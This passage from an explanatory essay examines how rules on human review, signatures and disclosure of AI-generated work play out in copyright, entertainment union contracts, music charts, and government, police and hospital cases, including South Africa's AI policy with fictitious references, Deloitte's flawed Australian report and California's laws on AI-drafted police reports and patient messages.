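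An institution needs different evidence for copyright than for Article 50(4). The EU's code accepts a general policy, but a US copyright claimant has to identify what a person created in the particular work. The Copyright Office also requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount. A publisher that leaves the AI label off a reviewed article in Europe may therefore have to disclose its use of AI to register the article in the United States. Keeping early drafts would help, because a log entry of "approved" shows that somebody accepted the text but not what they contributed to it.

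### What writers and performers have negotiated

Film writers had a practical reason to care about the difference between writing a script and reviewing one. A producer could generate a screenplay with AI and pay a writer the lower rate for rewriting someone else's script, even if she had to rethink most of it.

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, and its next contract limited how studios could use AI. The contract didn't recognise AI as a writer, and studios couldn't use a generated draft to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio couldn't require them to.

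The 2023 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, required studios, with limited exceptions, to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of the actor or using one to create new performances. Studios generally had to give the actor a reasonably specific description of any new use they planned. The writers' contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so producers need to check which terms apply now.

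SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with the major record labels, which runs to 2026, reserves the words "artist" and "singer" for humans. A label must get a singer's consent and pay her before releasing a recording that uses a digital replica of her voice. The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without this term, a company could keep producing an actor's performances while she was on strike.

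An actor gives this kind of consent before the performance exists, so she has the same reason as the singer in the health department's jingle to want a right to refuse the finished version. Producers may resist because one actor could then delay a film. A reasonable compromise would let her refuse only changes in meaning and give her two days to decide.

### Prizes and charts

The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, decided in 2023 that only human creators can win them. A song with AI-generated elements can still compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. A songwriter who has an AI voice sing her song could therefore enter it for a songwriting award but not for a vocal performance award.

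The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances at the Oscars it awarded in March 2026, but that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. This rule lets voters recognise a director who used AI inventively, but it is loose enough that two voters who disagree about what "the heart" means can both say they followed it.

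Music charts have traditionally ranked songs by sales and plays, regardless of who made them. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's US chart of country song downloads. Two months later, Sweden's official chart excluded "Jag vet, du är inte min", a hit by an artist called Jacub, under a rule against songs that are mainly AI-generated. The people behind the song said they had used AI as a tool in a process that humans controlled.

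They might have been telling the truth and still have broken the rule. A producer can choose the mood, reject dozens of versions and approve the final mix while a machine composes and sings nearly all of it. "Mainly" is also hard to measure, because a chart company would have to weigh a generated voice against lyrics that a person wrote. Listening to the track won't show who did what, and a songwriter may be unable to prove that she wrote any of it unless she kept her notebooks, demo recordings and session files.

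## Government offices, police and hospitals

A jobseeker can't switch benefits departments the way a listener can skip a generated song, and few people can choose their police force or the hospital an ambulance takes them to. People who rely on these institutions also rarely see the drafts and internal reports behind a decision, so they depend on somebody inside to find the mistakes.

### South Africa's invented references

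South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list included sources that don't exist. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes what he and his director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee in May.

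The draft had 86 pages and 67 references, at least six of them fictitious. It had passed internal review and received cabinet approval. Two officials later acknowledged undisclosed use of ChatGPT during editing. According to ITWeb's *MPs question minister's handling of revised AI policy*, Malatsi admitted that the department had no system of its own for verifying documents in such cases. Each reader could therefore have assumed that someone earlier had checked the references.

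The six false entries looked normal. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces a letter that lists them, including an article on "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, with volume, issue and page numbers. A lawyer might have wondered why a philosophy journal had published a survey of legislation, but a cabinet minister reading the policy had no reason to question the entry.

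A small check would probably have exposed the problem, since one false reference would have been reason enough to check the rest. A random sample of ten of the 67 references had about a 64% chance of including at least one of the six false ones. Checking 20 would have raised the chance to about 89% and taken half an hour, at a minute and a half each.

Jordan-Dyani told the committee that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. She did not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. At least five of the six titles mention South Africa, so a Chilean document seems an unlikely source. However, ChatGPT could have replaced Chilean references with local-sounding ones.

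Malatsi considered the failure to disclose AI use one of the most serious problems. Disclosure might have made a reviewer more suspicious, but someone would still have had to look up the references to stop the false ones from reaching cabinet, and that check would have worked without disclosure. The same department had said in 2025 that its approach to AI, especially generative AI, focused on keeping a human in the loop (ITWeb, 2025). People handled this draft at every stage, but apparently nobody was assigned to check its sources.

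The communications department suspended the two officials while it investigated. Days earlier, the home affairs department had suspended two of its own over false references in a white paper on immigration, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026). Members of parliament worried that the communications officials were scapegoats. If the officials used ChatGPT and hid it, it is fair to blame them for that, but they did not decide to publish a policy without checking its references. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

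Malatsi appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the policy's evidence and references, while the department continues to draft it. The experts know the subject, but they need to see the text after its last edit. The department first aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027, and *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi later promised one by March. In November, the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026). Better checking may prevent another false reference, but parliament can't hold the department to account if the people who know about the draft may not discuss it.

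### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report in July 2025, and the department published it.

With the department's agreement, Deloitte used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the framework's computer code. Shortly before delivery, its team also used AI for what Deloitte called publishing tasks. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance, the firm said staff had given the system a summary of a court case to shorten, and a source list and draft citations to "complete and format".

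The completed citations included two books falsely attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. Fortune (2025) also reports an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the false references and alerted journalists.

Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and corrected some errors, but not all. It had trained them to compare output with the source material. The letter doesn't explain why the review failed, but formatting citations may have seemed too minor to need much care. A person doing this moves commas and italics, but a language model rewrites the whole citation and can change the title. A reviewer who checked only the style would have missed the invented books. Finding them required comparing each footnote with the original source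 list, which ordinary software could have helped with.

To find one of the report's errors, someone had to open the cited article, because checking only that it existed would have missed the problem. According to a journalist's enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report gave a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a principle of software design. The journalist said that Carney's article argued against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare.

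The department was also meant to check the report, or at least to know enough to decide how carefully to check it. Deloitte acknowledged it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. It told the finance department that it had explained the cause of the errors to the employment department. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says Deloitte refunded that amount.

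Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review, and the firm sent a corrected report on 26 September. According to its covering letter, the new version discloses the agreed use of AI to analyse code, but the letter does not mention any disclosure of the AI tools that had damaged the citations. A reader of such a disclosure would learn that Deloitte had used AI but might suspect the wrong part of the report. In February 2026, the department also replaced this version to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

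Deloitte said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. That is plausible for conclusions based on the computer code, but less reassuring where the report relied on legal scholarship, because citations are meant to let readers check whether the scholarship supports the claims.

Western Australia later imposed a heavier penalty over AI errors in another Deloitte report, on a merger of three universities. The state demanded the full A$166,000 fee back and suspended the firm from most government contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. A suspension like this gives a large consultancy much more reason to pay for checking than a partial refund does.

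### What two governments tell their staff

Australia's finance department decides when its own staff must disclose their use of AI partly by asking whether a person has checked the result. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, they must disclose it in any of these situations:

- The AI content significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations.
- Readers could mistake the content for human work.
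- No expert in the subject has checked it.
- Law or ethics requires disclosure.

They needn't disclose routine drafting or summarising that a staff member has reviewed and approved. A staff member who asked AI to tidy the citations in a report and then approved them might well consider this routine, so the exemption could cover the task that went wrong at Deloitte. The department could prevent this by treating citations and quotations as never routine, or by requiring the reviewer to compare them with the originals.

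The department controls tools as well as items, according to a copy of its public AI statement kept by ANU Cybernetics. Staff have standing approval for low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with Microsoft's Copilot. For other uses, they must complete an impact assessment and register the use. The government also ordered each of its 104 main public bodies to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026. Just over five weeks before the deadline, 37 had done so, according to the Department of Finance (2026).

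Australia's industry department promises that it doesn't use AI to make decisions affecting people or organisations without human oversight. The APS AI Tracker reproduces the department's statement in *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The promise would mean more if the department said whether the overseer reads the person's file.

The British government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages". It says nobody can approve a chatbot's answers one by one while the public waits, so officials have to test such tools thoroughly before release and keep checking them in use. Separately, central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public.

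The British approach is better suited to a chatbot that answers thousands of questions about bin collections, because it puts people where they can be useful. The Australian approach gives more guidance to an official working on a single briefing paper. A citizen who was refused a payment by letter would not learn under either approach whether anyone had read the letter before it was sent.

### West Midlands Police and a match nobody played

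In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which included the council and the emergency services, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had assessed the match as high risk. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier game between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. West Ham was playing the Greek club Olympiacos on the supposed date.

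The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI and attributed the mistake to a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot, and that he had only just found out. Two days later, the government published the initial findings of Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary.

Cooke identified eight inaccuracies in the force's evidence, including the invented match. The force had also claimed that Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam, but the Dutch figure was 1,200. Cooke found "confirmation bias" in how the force had looked for evidence to support a ban instead of following the evidence. It overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and understated the threat to them. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and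 he retired that week.

A fixture list would have shown that the West Ham match never happened, but a reviewer who already favours a ban has little reason to check an item that supports it. The Copilot error was therefore partly a result of this bias, which a rule about AI wouldn't fix. A force could assign one officer to look for evidence against the proposed decision, with access to the original sources and enough authority to delay the report. That officer might also have caught the figure for the Dutch police, which had nothing to do with Copilot.

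Guildford's evidence to the committee also shows why a force needs to record where its information came from. He was answerable for the report, but for weeks he gave the wrong explanation. A note beside the West Ham entry saying "Copilot, not verified" would have let him answer correctly, and might have led someone to remove the entry before the group saw it.

### What California requires of police reports

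California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police forces to keep a record when officers use AI to write reports. The official report must state that AI wrote all or part of it and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true.

The force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the AI system and which video or audio recordings the system worked from. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat an error in it as something the officer said. But the lawyer can compare the draft with the official report and ask about the differences.

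Suppose the AI draft says that a man "pulled away" when an officer took his arm, but the official report says that he "lunged". The recording may show which is right. If the force had deleted the draft, nobody else would know that the officer had changed the word, so she would never have to explain why.

In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One, a widely used product from the police supplier Axon, did not save the original draft. The group quoted an Axon product manager who said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Disclosure is a real burden for them, but it is also the reason keeping the draft helps a defendant.

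A first draft is less informative when the officer has changed nothing, because the draft may have been accurate or she may have signed it without reading it. The law doesn't require the force to record how long she had the draft open or whether she replayed the footage.

### Whether a signed draft is the officer's own account

Officers have long signed reports that someone else typed, and signing an AI draft makes an officer responsible for it in much the same way. Supporters of AI drafting add that body-camera audio records people's words better than an officer remembers them hours later. In their view, an officer who reads the draft, corrects it and swears that it is true has given her account, even if the AI chose the wording.

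In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept reports written with the help of AI, because an officer who missed a mistake would be certifying something false. They described one otherwise excellent draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, objects to AI-drafted police reports because a recording doesn't show what an officer noticed, thought or feared, and reading a fluent AI draft first may alter her memory of the event. The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson points out that a police report also influences charging decisions, bail and plea bargains. In most American criminal cases the defendant pleads guilty, so no one questions the officer about her report in court.

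The officer's memory matters in cases like the Oklahoma City sergeant's, where the AI draft gave a colour for the suspects' car that he didn't remember hearing. He could confirm the colour from the audio and truthfully sign the report. But if he had stopped a car of that colour during the search, a court might need to know whether he already knew the colour when he stopped it. The audio proves that someone said it within range of his microphone, but only the sergeant can say whether he heard it, and after reading the draft he may no longer be sure.

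The signed report is therefore adequate as a promise that the facts are accurate, but it is weaker evidence of what the officer knew. A police force can preserve that evidence by having officers dictate a few sentences about what they saw and why they acted before they open the draft. This extra step is worth taking for an arrest, a search or any use of force, because the officer's reasons at the time help decide whether she acted lawfully. It may not be worth taking for a stolen bicycle with no suspect.

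*No man's hand* (2024), a randomised trial by Ian Adams and colleagues with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that AI did not make officers write reports any faster, although saving time is the usual argument for AI drafts. Later products may save time, but a force that has not measured a saving has little reason to refuse an officer two minutes to give her own account.

### Patient messages in California

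Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to contact a person. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout a chatbot conversation, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

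The clinic doesn't need the notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't specify what the reviewer must compare the message with, how long the review should take, or whether anyone must record it.

Replacing the warning label with human review is sensible if the reviewer knows the patient and opens her record. A nurse who sees that a draft recommends ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease can correct it, which is better than sending it with a label. However, the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in the Baltimore–Washington experiment would probably have counted as having read and reviewed the messages, so their patients could have received the errors without the label.

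The waiver also removes a second chance to catch mistakes. A patient knows which tablets she takes and what she told the doctor, so she can notice errors that a busy professional misses. She is more likely to look for them if she knows that a machine wrote the first version. A clinic could keep both checks by adding one line: "AI helped to draft this message, and Dr Lopez reviewed it." The patient would then also know whom to ask about the message.

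### What patients and clinicians think

Patients may like a message less when told that AI wrote it, but the evidence suggests that the difference is small. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. On average, respondents preferred AI-written replies to human-written ones, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply. More than three-quarters were satisfied whatever they were told about the author. The messages were hypothetical, and people may feel differently when the reply concerns a frightening symptom of their own.

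Clinics have good reason to tell people where a message came from despite the small drop in satisfaction in these results, because people can be content with a message and still want to know its source.

AI scribes raise a different problem because the patient may never read the note. Assembly Bill 3030 covers communications to patients, so it doesn't apply to a note that stays in the medical record. Some patients welcome a scribe because the doctor can look at them instead of at a keyboard. Others don't want a company to process a recording of what they say about their marriage or their drinking. Reviewing the finished note doesn't address that objection, so these patients need a chance to refuse before the recording starts.

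AI scribes appeal to clinicians because they reduce typing in the evening. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025) followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians who agree to try a scribe may be the ones most likely to benefit, so the scribe may not have caused the whole drop.

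AI-drafted replies can add work. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to AI drafts spent about 22% more time reading messages, sent replies about 18% longer, and took no less time to reply. Some of the extra reading time may have gone to checking the drafts, which patients would want. If managers treat this checking as waste and cut the time allowed for it, replies will be faster but contain more mistakes.

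### Review, signature and disclosure compared

Review can improve an AI output, a signature identifies who is responsible for it, and disclosure lets the people who receive it decide how much to trust it. The rules in this table combine these measures in different ways. The last two rows repeat rules for publishers and lawyers.

| Rule | Review | Signature | Disclosure | Reason it mainly serves |
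|---|---|---|---|---|
| California police reports | Required | Required, verifying the facts | Always | Answerability |
| California patient messages | Optional | None | Unless a licensed or certified professional has reviewed the message | Preventing errors |
| Australian finance department | Expected if staff want to leave routine drafts undisclosed | None | For influential or unchecked content, among other cases | Preventing errors |
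| British *AI Playbook* | At suitable stages, which may be before release | None | Separate public records for some tools | Preventing errors |
| EU texts on matters of public interest | Optional | None, but someone must hold editorial responsibility | Unless someone has reviewed the text | Answerability |
| Tenth Circuit filings from January 2027 | A person must verify the citations | Required | None | Both |

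Three of these rules let an institution skip disclosure if it reviews the item. This gives it a reason to pay for reviewers, but also a reason to call a quick glance a review. The person affected can't tell which happened, because they get no notice either way. Such a rule works best if the institution has to show on request who reviewed the item and what they compared it with.

California is right to require police to disclose that AI helped write a report, even when an officer has reviewed it carefully. The defendant needs to know so that his lawyer can ask for the first draft and the footage. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies at an earlier stage, requiring developers of high-risk systems to build in the means of oversight.

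The rules do less to serve the other two reasons for oversight. A doctor can satisfy California's law by reading an AI-drafted message about a terminal diagnosis, without thinking about how the patient will receive it or offering to talk. The notice on an unreviewed message tells the patient how to contact a person, but that person needn't have the power to change her treatment. If an insurer refuses to pay for the treatment, she needs someone who can reopen the decision.

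Hospitals could adopt one part of the police law without waiting for legislators, by keeping the first AI draft of each message to a patient beside the version they send. They could then count how many errors their staff removed and how many their staff introduced. The drafts would contain private medical information, so hospitals would have to protect them as carefully as the rest of the record.
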